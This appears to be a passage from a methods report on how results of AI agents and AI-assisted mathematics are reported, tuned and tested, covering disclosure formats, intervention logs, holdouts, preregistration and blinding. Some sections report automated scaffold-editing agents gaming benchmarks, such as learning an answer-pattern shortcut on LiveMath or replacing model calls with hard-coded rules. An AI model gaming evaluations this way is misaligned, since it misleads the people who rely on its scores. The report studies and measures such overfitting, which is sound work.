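A reader who knows the number of runs, the rule for choosing among them and the noise per run can use the best-of-k formula to estimate how much luck raised the reported result. If the reader also knows what people had seen, they can tell whether those people could have fitted the pipeline to the test tasks, though not how much they did so.

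Researchers have proposed several formats, mostly in mathematics, for reporting who did what when AI contributes to research, but none covers the whole list.

### Interaction cards and a two-axis classification

Two of the formats come from *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. Feng and colleagues consulted eleven mathematicians, who wanted more openness about the AI's role and the importance of the results. Feng and colleagues point out that AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their systems did. Mathematicians also have a reason to, because a paper attracts more attention if AI seems to have done much of the work.

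A human-AI interaction card lists, in order, what people asked or did and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. Aletheia's team also made one for First Proof. The paper prints three:

- For a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, a person asked about three families of groups in turn. Aletheia solved each case correctly.
- For a paper on independent sets (sets of points in a network with no two directly connected), Gemini Deep Think proved a first inequality. Aletheia then outlined a proof of a harder one, and the human authors worked out the details.
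- For a paper that began with a problem posed by Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved the original problem. People generalised it, Gemini Deep Think suggested a further generalisation without a rigorous proof, and people extended and proved that.

The cards make it easy to see who did what. In the work on independent sets, for example, the AI supplied the strategy and people filled in the proof, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

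The classification gives each result a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical significance. H means people produced the core mathematics and the AI's contribution was minor, C means both contributed something essential, and A means the AI produced the core without essential human intervention. A result at level 0 is suitable as a contest problem or student exercise. Level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper, level 2 is publishable, level 3 is a major advance of the kind that appears in the top five journals, and level 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. Feng and colleagues rate the eigenweights paper A2 and the independent-sets paper C2.

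Separating the axes prevents the common misunderstanding that a new answer is necessarily significant. Aletheia answered four Erdős questions that apparently nobody had answered before, but three of the four answers have a significance of 0.

The letter A describes only where the mathematics came from. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 212 possible solutions, which mathematicians then checked. Of the 200 they could definitely judge, 63 were technically correct, but only 13, under 2% of the problems attempted, answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues report all these figures because people tend to report only successes on public forums. A reader who saw only "A1" beside one solution would not know about the other 699 attempts.

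The cards have the same gap. The eigenweights card shows three questions and three correct answers, but the cards omit two facts disclosed in the paper. According to the text, this paper and two others grew out of unexpected successes in a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress on most of those problems. According to a footnote, other models received the same prompt as Aletheia for the harder inequality, and the authors found only Aletheia's answer useful.

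Cards can also make a project look tidier than it was. Feng and colleagues call the exchange behind the generalised Erdős paper "too messy to replicate exactly", but the paper's card has five neat steps. The card on independent sets credits the first proof to Gemini 3 Deep Think and the text to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The cards start with a finished agent, so they don't show how engineers developed its prompts and verification steps.

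Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs for any result rated C or A. This would let readers check a card, but authors would still decide which prompts are important.

### Six levels of autonomy

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes a single scale for the autonomy of scientific AI systems.

| Level | What people do |
|---|---|
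| 0: None | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task | Define one task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly, for example to select or approve ideas |
| 3: Closed loop | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4: Research programme | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
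| 5: Open-ended | Take no part in the process of discovery |

"Autonomous" can mean different things, because King's scale classifies systems while the letters H, C and A classify results. Feng and colleagues gave the eigenweights paper their highest autonomy rating. On King's scale, the same work looks closer to level 1, because people defined each task and interpreted the answer. Both descriptions are fair, since Aletheia did all the mathematics but somebody else chose the questions.

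King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and significance. A system at autonomy level 5 could produce trivial or incorrect work, and people might supervise a very capable system closely for safety or legal reasons. But an autonomy level describes how a system normally operates, so it can't show whether somebody rescued a particular run.

King proposes a machine-readable record for each claim that lists the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, and keeps human and machine contributions separate. The system's memory would also preserve negative results. Unlike the levels, this would cover failed experiments, but researchers would have to build record-keeping into the system from the start.

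### Tracing each idea

The most detailed of these formats is a provenance table, which traces each idea in a paper to a person or a system. *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues* (Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) includes one with sixteen rows. A Chowla set is a subset of a finite group that has fewer elements than the order of any element in it. An element's order is the smallest number of copies of it that combine to give the identity. The team used a simplified version of Google's Co-Scientist, which generates several solutions, criticises and ranks them, and improves the best.

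Each row gives the AI's output, its role in the final paper and the human contribution. The AI derived the main formula, and people checked and simplified the proof. The AI also suggested directions for a question about how the largest such sets grow, but people supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. Aliabadi and colleagues do not treat an estimate such as "80% from the AI" as a measurement, because any such figure is subjective.

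Two rows show how hard attribution is, even for careful authors. One credits the AI with translating the idea from groups to field extensions, another algebraic structure. But the same appendix states that the first author had introduced this definition in 2025, and that the system searched the web and retrieved his posts about it. Another row credits the AI with identifying the largest intermediate field as what limits the size of these objects, but the human prompt had already asked for an answer "in terms of the largest proper intermediate field". Readers can see this because the appendix includes the prompt. Aliabadi and colleagues acknowledge that attribution depends on how people interpret the logs, and the excerpts they print are selected and edited for length.

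Every row concerns something that reached the final paper. The mathematicians also rejected incorrect suggestions, but the table has no place for them.

| Format | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction card | The main exchanges in one project | Failed prompts, other models tried, how engineers built the agent |
| Two-axis classification | Who produced the core of one result, and how significant it is | The number of attempts, who selected among them, the scaffold's history |
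| Six autonomy levels | The stages of research that people normally control | Human help in a particular run, failures, the scaffold's history |
| Provenance table | The origin of each idea in the final paper | Rejected ideas, the number of runs, earlier versions of the scaffold |

These omissions matter less for a proof than for a benchmark score. But none of the four formats would have revealed that LangChain's developers repeatedly edited their scaffold after studying failures on the test tasks.

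### How often researchers disclose these facts

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the best available figures, for 24 AI research systems that can be run.

| What the developers disclosed | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people enter the process | 88% (21) |
| Code | 83% (20) |
| How they selected results | 67% (16) |
| Random seeds or records of runs | 38% (9) |

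Outsiders can therefore usually read a system's code, but in most cases they can't see what happened in a particular run. The 88% figure tells them little about this, because it covers where people can step in, not what they did there, and choosing a topic is enough to count as a human entry point. The other three systems run without human input once started, so they had no entry point to disclose. Because nobody records hidden human labour, it is unsurprising that the survey lists it as a plausible risk rather than a documented failure.

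The survey reports that some of its figures are uncertain. One person coded all the systems, and a second independently coded ten. They agreed on 90% of the codes for released materials, but only 60% for selection and 50% for autonomy. If two people each answered "yes" at random for two-thirds of systems, they would agree 56% of the time, so 60% is barely better than chance. But the second coder had read only abstracts, which rarely mention selection, so the disagreement doesn't show that the original codes are wrong. The figures for code and run records are fairly reliable, and the 67% for selection is a rough indication.

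Even a correct "yes" for disclosure in the survey may not help readers assess a specific claim. The survey lists The AI Scientist-v2 among the systems whose developers disclosed their selection, but when Sakana AI announced the system's peer-review success, it didn't say how many papers the team had chosen from.

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, met the same problem when they tried to classify 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory. They use separate labels for who formulated the problem, how the AI helped to solve it, who verified the argument and who wrote the explanation. For the solution, the choices are a direct prompt, an extended collaboration or an automated search. In 11 of the 24 cases, the original authors had disclosed too little to assign any of these labels. One paper credits GPT-5.5 Pro with finding a counterexample to a ten-year-old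 conjecture, but readers can't tell whether the model found it after one prompt or a long conversation with experts.

Requiring a statement doesn't ensure that it is informative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) analysed 13,867 statements about AI use from two computer science conferences. These statements mostly concern help that AI gave to human authors, not help that people gave to an agent, but they show how authors respond to a vague rule. The paper also examined the policies of four major professional societies, none of which specifies what details to give. One statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and it contained every detail that readers in the paper's survey expected.

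The same survey of 109 researchers found that respondents considered disclosure less necessary when a human closely supervised the AI. That norm is reasonable for judging whether an author did her own work. But when a paper makes a claim about what an agent can do, close supervision makes disclosure more necessary, because the supervision is then the main thing a reader needs to know about.

### What clinical researchers must report

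Medical researchers have more specific guidelines for AI systems that advise doctors. DECIDE-AI covers early studies with real patients, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of clinical trials. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop DECIDE-AI.

The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, requires researchers to report any changes to the AI system during the study, with the timing and reason for each and any change in outcomes afterwards. They must also describe the intended users, how far users agreed with the system's recommendations, and when and why users departed from them. The item on changes is very close to an intervention log, and for agent research it lacks only a note of what the person making the change had seen.

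Under the general CONSORT checklist, trial reports should describe important changes to the methods after a trial begins. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* lists the items that CONSORT-AI adds, which include the version of the algorithm, its input and output data, the expertise its users need, and the procedure for acting on its recommendations. CONSORT-AI also calls for an analysis of errors, as the review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* notes. The review urges researchers to document when clinicians override a model.

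DECIDE-AI suits early studies, in which developers expect to change the system, while CONSORT-AI suits trials, which are supposed to test a settled one. Agent researchers often change and test a system on the same tasks, so they need DECIDE-AI's record of changes as well as CONSORT-AI's exact description of the version tested. A guideline doesn't guarantee that researchers will comply, though. When experts were drafting CONSORT-AI, journal editors told them that trial reports often left out these details.

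### An example of an intervention log

An intervention log is a dated record of each adjustment, the reason for it, and what the person who made it had seen by then. Suppose a team builds an agent that answers questions about building permits from a city's archive. The team has 50 development tasks and 100 test tasks.

| Date | What the team did and why | What they had seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
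| 4 May | Told the agent to check whether a permit is still valid, because it kept citing expired ones | 19 failed development tasks | Development score rose from 62% to 70% |
| 6 May | Tried six wordings of that instruction and kept the best | Development scores | Scores from 66% to 76% |
| 11 May | Restarted the first test run from the beginning after a server outage, as a rule written on 1 May allowed | An error message, no test scores | Test score of 64% |
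| 12 May | Doubled the limit on tool calls, because the agent ran out on long cases | The test score and 12 failed test tasks | Test score of 71% |
| 13 May | Ran the unchanged pipeline twice more, to check the result | The 71% score | Test scores of 67% and 73% |

The team could truthfully write that its agent solved 73% of the test tasks, and release the final code and prompt. A summary based on the log would read:

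> The final pipeline solved 70% of the 100 test tasks on average over three runs (71%, 67% and 73%), after we had read 12 failed test attempts and doubled the limit on tool calls. Before that change, the pipeline scored 64% in its only complete test run, which we had restarted once after a server outage, under a rule fixed beforehand. We built that earlier version on 50 separate tasks, using the best of six prompt wordings.

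The summary removes 3 points from the headline score that were due to luck. It also shows that 64% is the only score measured while the test tasks were still held out, before they became development tasks on 12 May.

The column for what people had seen is essential. Without it, readers couldn't tell that the 12 May edit drew on the test and the 4 May edit did not, since both fix a general weakness that the developers noticed in failed attempts. The development scores matter less to readers and can go in an appendix with the full log.

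### Would full reporting be enough?

Most of the bias in reported results is arguably a failure of reporting. Presenting the best of five attempts does not mislead readers if the paper says so. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with human gates supports this view. They published their counting rule and detailed figures, so readers can check the headline failure rate.

A practical objection is that full records are too long to read. One study of random variation, by Bjarnason and colleagues, produced 60,000 trajectories. Tian and Narayanan suggest publishing both a complete record for machines and a short explanation for people. They recognise that the two must agree, but the provenance table on Chowla sets shows how easily a summary can differ from the record. Software can help to compare them, as Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor did for nearly 5,000 runs. A long record can be useful even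 if hardly anyone reads it all, because readers can use it to check a specific claim they doubt.

Logs also omit decisions that nobody writes down, and people can't reliably recall them later, as some of AlphaEvolve's users found. Software can record every edit and run automatically, but the developer has to note her reasons and what she had seen, preferably on the same day. Even a perfect log can't include the edits she would have made if different tasks had failed, which are Gelman and Loken's "forking paths". The only way to address those is to restrict her choices beforehand.

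A company that considers its prompts and scaffolds trade secrets can still disclose the number of runs, the dates of changes and the rule for selecting results without revealing a prompt. Feng and colleagues released Aletheia's raw prompts and outputs while describing its internal workings only in outline. OpenAI, by contrast, published examples that imitate the messages its staff sent during First Proof. Outsiders can't confirm a company's count of its runs, however. The First Proof organisers later avoided this problem by running the systems themselves, but they accepted only systems built on public models.

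The most serious objection is that disclosure doesn't measure the bias. In the permit example, the average rose from 64% to 70% after the team doubled the limit on tool calls. A higher limit should help with long cases outside the test set too, so much of the gain may be real. But the team chose this change because of failures on the test tasks, and ran the earlier version only once. If the noise is about 3 points per run, as it was among the three final runs, luck could also account for much of the difference, and even a fully detailed log couldn't show how much of the gain is real.

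Readers can still see from the log which measurements are missing. Somebody could run the earlier version several more times and then test both versions on new permit questions. Without the log, nobody outside the team would know that an earlier version existed. Full reporting therefore corrects misleading descriptions and lets readers allow for much of the luck, but they can't know how closely the pipeline was fitted to the test tasks until somebody does the extra runs.

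## Limiting what adjustment can do to a result

Readers can use an intervention log to see where bias may have entered a result. To prevent or measure this bias, a team has to restrict what people can change or see, or run the comparisons that the log shows are missing. Each remedy addresses only part of the problem, so most projects need several.

### Freezing the pipeline and testing it once

A pipeline is frozen if nobody changes it from a stated moment until the team reports its results. If the team freezes it before anyone has seen the held-out tasks and then tests it on them once, the team can't have adjusted the pipeline to fit those tasks and can't choose the better of several runs.

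*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of an agent that searches for answers in text and images. An automatic procedure improved the scaffold using 100 development tasks from the same source as the test tasks. The developers then froze the code, prompts and configuration and ran the test once. The new scaffold scored 28.6%, compared with 26.8% for the original.

Testing once removes the bias from picking a run, but not the noise. If runs on this benchmark vary as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so luck could easily explain a gain of 1.8. The further results are more persuasive, because the same frozen scaffold raised the scores of two other models by 1.4 and 4.0 points and also helped on three search benchmarks that had played no part in its development. Because single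 runs are noisy, testing "once" should mean running each pipeline several times in one planned session and reporting every run.

The main drawback of holding out tasks is a smaller test set. Splitting the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in half would leave about 45 for the test, and the score from a single run could then have a standard deviation of up to 7.5 points. Developers also can't learn from failures on the held-out half.

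### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

Results on held-out tasks support claims only about similar tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those its developers could see. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the level of generality each seemed intended to test.

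| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as US school mathematics | New problems of that kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change, such as booking flights on websites that change their layout | Problems under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | New kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
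| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The count included even benchmarks whose designers had only said they intended to create a held-out set. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one.

STeP, the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark with copies of six websites, solved 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next best agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. That procedure fails if the site changes its address format, and it doesn't help on sites the developers have never seen. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame STeP's developers, who wanted to automate tasks known in advance. But a company choosing an agent for ordinary web browsing would learn little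 from STeP's score.

Several recent benchmarks hold tasks back, mostly at the first level. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, holds back a private set of tasks built in the same way as the public ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a private seed to generate a fresh case for each of its 41 families of engineering problem. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the fresh ones. These scores give no sign of overfitting to the public set, but they are so close to the maximum that overfitting would be hard to see. Both designs can expose an agent that has memorised particular tasks, but they would not expose rules that work only for these families of task.

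Tests on new domains are rarer. HAL, a public leaderboard, covers nine agent benchmarks, but according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), 11 of its 13 agents have results on only one of them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a better arrangement, which tests on held-out tasks from five benchmarks that were used in development and on five other benchmarks that the first stage of development did not use.

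The choice of level can reverse a conclusion. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), an automatic search produced a scaffold for sorting texts into categories, with separate prompts for datasets that had long labels or many labels. On three datasets from new domains, the share of questions the model got right at least once in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with this scaffold than with the original. But tuned scaffolds can carry over. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a scaffold with GPT-5.4, froze it and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score on held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%.

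Held-out tasks can share a flaw with the development set even when the two are properly separated. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied three procedures in which an AI agent repeatedly edits a scaffold. One of its benchmarks was LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 development questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option was right all 21 times, and all three procedures learned to choose it. The held-out questions had the same pattern. With one small model, the finished scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its held-out score of 60% was therefore a poor measure of mathematical ability.

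### Handing the test to someone else

A team that holds its own test tasks can repeat a disappointing test without disclosing the repeat. An independent tester prevents this, and also stops the team from intervening to save a failing run or changing how a run is counted afterwards. The First Proof organisers ran the systems themselves from the second batch on for this reason. However, an independent tester needs access to the system and may get worse results from it than its developers could.

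Independent testing alone doesn't stop developers from choosing which results to report. Chatbot Arena's operators were independent of Meta, but their rules let a company enter many private variants and publish the score of one. An independent tester also has to limit the number of entries or publish all their scores.

### Vaccaro's preregistration template

Held-out tasks don't restrict other choices, such as how to count crashes, how many retries to allow and which runs to average. Researchers who preregister a study commit to these choices in a public, dated plan before they collect results. Psychologists adopted preregistration after large projects failed to reproduce many published findings. In a 2015 project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but 36% of the replications did.

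Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents asks researchers to record:

- the exact version of each model, its settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries
- every prompt word for word, including system messages and worked examples
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- the rules for excluding refusals and malformed answers, and the version and prompt of any model that grades answers
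- the main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for a conclusion
- every variant they will use to check robustness, with a promise to report them all

They also confirm that they have not started collecting data. They can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

For studies that have to adapt as they go, the template allows staged designs, in which researchers write down beforehand how they will respond to particular results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Researchers testing agents could similarly commit to doubling the time limit for every system if more than 5% of development attempts run out of time. Such a rule still changes the pipeline in response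 to results, but the researchers can't choose the change after seeing those results. The results that trigger the change should not count towards the final score.

Planning in such detail takes time, and researchers may have to report an analysis that they later realise was not the best one. Preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results than others, which is some evidence that preregistration reduces bias. But the difference may also arise because researchers who choose to preregister study different questions.

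### Objections to preregistration

Vaccaro also answers Horton's objection that cheap experiments make plans pointless. Reviews of published studies are cheap to redo too, yet researchers now register them because they have so much freedom over which studies to include. She is right that a team can still use such freedom to shape its own results. Low cost does let sceptics rerun a doubtful experiment the same day, which psychologists could not do, but this protects readers only if somebody does it.

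A second objection is that researchers can explore first and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro answers that the template calls for the pilot history, and that a written record makes lying riskier. This works better against carelessness than dishonesty. Someone could run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register it that evening and run it again the next day, and the record would look correct. Test tasks held by someone else would prevent this, because the researchers couldn't practice on them beforehand.

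Open code doesn't reveal the abandoned versions, but it can be more useful for agent benchmarks than Vaccaro acknowledges. Outsiders can run the published pipeline on new tasks to detect whether it was fitted to the old ones, without knowing its history. Behavioural experiments often have no such test set, so the case for preregistering them is stronger.

Any single registered pipeline is arbitrary, since thousands of others would have been just as reasonable. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results. Researchers still have to decide what belongs in the set, but each choice matters less. If running every pipeline costs too much, they can run a random sample. Twenty of the 432 pipelines in the earlier example would give a fair estimate of the average and some idea of the spread, although the average may include pipelines that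 no competent developer would use.

Preregistration need not slow agent development, because only the final test requires a fixed plan. But it can't undo earlier tuning, because a team that has already adjusted its prompt on the test tasks can register that prompt and keep the whole advantage.

### Rationing what a test reveals

Fresh tasks are expensive, so teams want to use the same held-out set more than once. Two algorithms from 2015 make this safer by standing between the developer and the test scores. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, called Thresholdout, the developer can see everything about the development set but has to ask the algorithm about the held-out set:

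1. The developer submits a pipeline.
2. The algorithm calculates its scores on the development and held-out sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the development score. The threshold itself varies slightly at random.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
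5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The developer therefore learns little about the held-out set except when a pipeline has overfitted, and even then the noise makes the answer less precise. Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 development and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. They built a classifier from the 500 random attributes that best matched the labels in both sets. When they reused the held-out set in the ordinary way, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 4-point threshold of the true accuracy.

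Agent benchmarks are far too small for this method. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing that ten answers are accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence takes about a million held-out tasks, even if the algorithm stops at the first case of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say the constants are not meant for direct use, and the method worked in their experiment with 10,000. With 100 tasks, chance alone can move a score by 5 points, so a 4-point threshold would often use up the budget on pipelines that had not overfitted.

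The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler. It stores the best score so far and reveals a new score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. In the practical version, the margin is s/√n, where n is the number of test examples and s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the new system's results and those of the previous best system.

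Suppose the best pipeline so far solves 60 of 100 tasks. A new one solves eight that the old one failed but fails five that the old one solved, for a total of 63. The margin, s/√n, is 3.6 points, which is more than the 3-point gain, so the Ladder returns 60 again. If the new pipeline had gained ten tasks and lost five, the margin would be 3.9 points and the Ladder would return 65. The Ladder therefore doesn't show small real gains until they add up to more than the margin.

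Blum and Hardt adapted their random-guess attack to the Ladder, and it raised the score no more than picking the best of the same number of random guesses would. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. The Ladder works less well if one contestant holds many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of test examples needed to keep the error below a given level then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

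Both algorithms rely on the developer seeing only the numbers they return. A developer who can also read transcripts of the held-out attempts bypasses them.

### Accounting for tuning effort

A comparison can be unfair even on fresh tasks if one system received more tuning than the other. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting performance as a function of tuning effort. The researchers try N random settings of a system and record the validation score V of each. They then estimate the best score that someone could expect after only n trials:

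E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

Each bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the recorded ones. Plotting the estimate against n gives a curve for each system, and the curves can cross. On a sentence-sentiment task, a simple statistical classifier did better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, and the network did better with more. After 50 trials the best scores were 40.5% for the network and 39.8% for the simple classifier. A reader with a small budget could not tell from those two scores alone which system to choose.

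The method can also reveal effort that a paper did not report. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published score of a well-known reading-comprehension model would take 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper gave no tuning budget. Of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased low, because the formula allows the same setting to be drawn more than once. If three settings score 60, 62 and 67, for example, the formula gives 64.6 for the best of two, but the higher score averages 65.3 across the three pairs of different settings.

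The curve suits random settings better than manual tuning, because a developer bases each edit on the previous ones. A team could instead give several developers the same scaffold and the same amount of time, as in the spreadsheet experiment, and report how much their results vary.

A simpler remedy is to give every system the same budget. The protocol in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) requires the same model and tools for each method, the same number of development episodes and the same number of attempts to update the agent. *HarnessBridge* (2026) lets each method use its standard construction procedure, but leaves existing scaffolds without one at their recommended settings. Dodge and colleagues point out that if the less-tuned system wins an unequal comparison like this, tuning it further would only strengthen the conclusion, but if the more-tuned system wins, the cause could be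 the system or the tuning.

*EngiAgent* (2026) argues that forcing one budget on very different designs penalises some of them unfairly, so it reports each method's running time, tokens and cost instead. Dodge and colleagues also doubt that any comparison is completely fair, because a popular method benefits from years of experience that no one can count. Someone deciding what to buy will find reported resource use more helpful than equal budgets, which are better suited to judging whether an idea works.

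Comparisons should also match the computing that finished pipelines use on each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared automatic scaffold editing with making more attempts. Each method had five rounds or attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, without access to the official tests. Averaged over three models, the original scaffold scored 68.2%, scaffold editing scored 67.4%, and five attempts with the original scaffold, with the model choosing the best, scored 72.3%. Editing can also win on a matched budget, as it did on the games of ARC-AGI-3, where editing the scaffold separately for each game beat repeated refinement of the agent's play by 80%.

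Researchers who want to compare models can lock the scaffold as well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when HAL's testers moved it to a different scaffold. Locking the scaffold removes such differences, but the chosen scaffold may still suit one model better than others.

### Hiding results from the people who make changes

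Physicists often use blind analysis, which means hiding a result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. In Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of a subatomic particle, two people outside the collaboration set the main clock slightly off its stated frequency and kept the offset secret. The physicists could look for errors and debate corrections, but they couldn't tell which choices moved the result towards the value they hoped for. They learned the offset only after finishing the analysis.

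Agent researchers could use blinding for decisions they have to make after a run. A colleague can label the pipelines A and B at random and hide their scores while the team decides which crashes had external causes. To check a faulty grader, reviewers can examine a mix of passes and failures without knowing which is which, so that they find false passes as readily as false failures. Blinding is weaker when people can tell from a transcript which agent produced it. It can also delay the discovery of a bug that an absurd score would have exposed at once.

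The test score is the most important thing to hide during development. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) builds this restriction into a benchmark in which AI agents improve other agents' scaffolds. The editing agent can read full records of its attempts on development tasks, but sees only an average score on separate validation tasks. The test tasks are kept out of its working environment, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. A server runs the test after the agent has nominated its final scaffold. Human teams can get the same protection by keeping the test tasks on a machine that the developers can't use.

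Validation tasks do not reliably help. Ding and colleagues tried choosing the final scaffold by its validation score instead of its development score, with the individual validation results hidden. Held-out performance improved in 10 of 16 cases and fell in the other 6.

Developers can't freeze a product forever, and medical regulators allow for this. In the United States, the maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies for approval. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

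A team developing an agent could adopt the same idea by listing the kinds of change it will allow and the test each must pass. Such a plan prevents improvised changes, but the team can still overfit if it tests every change on the same tasks. The team also has to state which changes fall outside the plan, such as a new model or a new use, and therefore require a full new test.

### Turning manual steps into code and removing them again

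If a person restarts crashed runs, asks for clearer proofs or picks the best of several answers, measuring how much this help adds requires repeating it many times. The simplest solution is to automate it. A program that restarts an agent after a server error, or asks it to write out every step, does the same thing in every run. It becomes part of the scaffold, so anyone can test the pipeline with and without it.

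Some help is hard to codify, because an expert who recognises a promising idea may not be able to state the rule behind that judgement. In that case, the team should describe its result as the joint work of a person and a model. Code can also preserve knowledge that came from the test. STeP's fixed procedures were repeatable but still specific to one benchmark. In an extreme case from Ding and colleagues, automatic edits turned a scaffold for simulated household tasks into 503 lines of fixed rules that solved every development task without ever calling the language model.

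The most direct way to measure an adjustment is to run the pipeline again without it. Ding and colleagues divide the gain from a series of scaffold edits into three parts by adding two comparisons:

- They run the original scaffold with as much computing per task as the final one uses. Any improvement over the original score is the part due to extra computing.
- They disable the shortcuts they can find in the final scaffold, such as memorised answers. The resulting drop is the part due to overfitting.
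- The remainder is the most that can be real improvement.

An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals. For one model on LiveMath, the edits raised the score by 18 questions out of 35. Shortcuts accounted for 14 of those questions and extra computing for two, leaving two that neither explained. Across the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing another 14%.

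The remainder can still include undetected fit. In two cases on SWE-bench Verified, this method assigned the entire gain to the remainder, yet the edited scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so researchers also need the held-out test. The method also requires judgement about what counts as a shortcut. For example, the rule that soap is usually found on a countertop holds in real kitchens and bathrooms as well as in the benchmark.

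### One project redesigned

LangChain's developers adjusted and scored their coding agent on the same 89 tasks. Suppose they repeated the project with 200 tasks and wanted to claim that their changes improve the agent on new tasks of the same kind.

1. Somebody outside the team divides the tasks at random into 100 for development and 100 held out, and keeps the held-out tasks and their scores.
2. The team registers the model version, the grader, the limits on time and tokens, a rule for restarts and the main comparison.
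3. The developers may make ten changes to the prompt, tools or other parts of the scaffold. They run the development tasks after each one and log what they had seen. A change that they later undo still counts.
4. They freeze the pipeline.
5. The outsider runs three pipelines five times each on the held-out tasks: the original, the tuned one, and the original with as much computing per task as the tuned one uses.
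6. The team rules on any disputed crashes without knowing which pipeline is which, and then reports the averages and all the individual runs.

The limit of ten changes makes the amount of tuning clear, so that the team can give a rival model the same ten changes. It isn't there to protect the held-out score, since hiding the tasks already does that. The project needs about 2,600 attempts. Development takes 1,100 of them, if the team runs the development tasks once for the original and once after each change, and the test takes 1,500. Kapoor and colleagues report that SWE-agent's developers capped spending at $4 per attempt. If each attempt cost that much, the total would be about $10,000.

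Suppose also that the difference between two pipelines varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points. The 95% margin of error on the average difference over 100 tasks is then about 8 points either way. All gains in the table are relative to the original pipeline.

| Gain in development | Gain on held-out tasks | Held-out gain from extra computing alone | What the team may conclude |
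|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 2 | The changes help on new tasks of this kind, by 4 to 20 points, and extra computing doesn't explain the gain |
| 14 | 12 | 11 | The tuned agent is better, but the team can't claim that the new design adds anything beyond extra computing |
| 14 | 3 | 2 | The test hasn't established an improvement, though one of up to 11 points remains possible |
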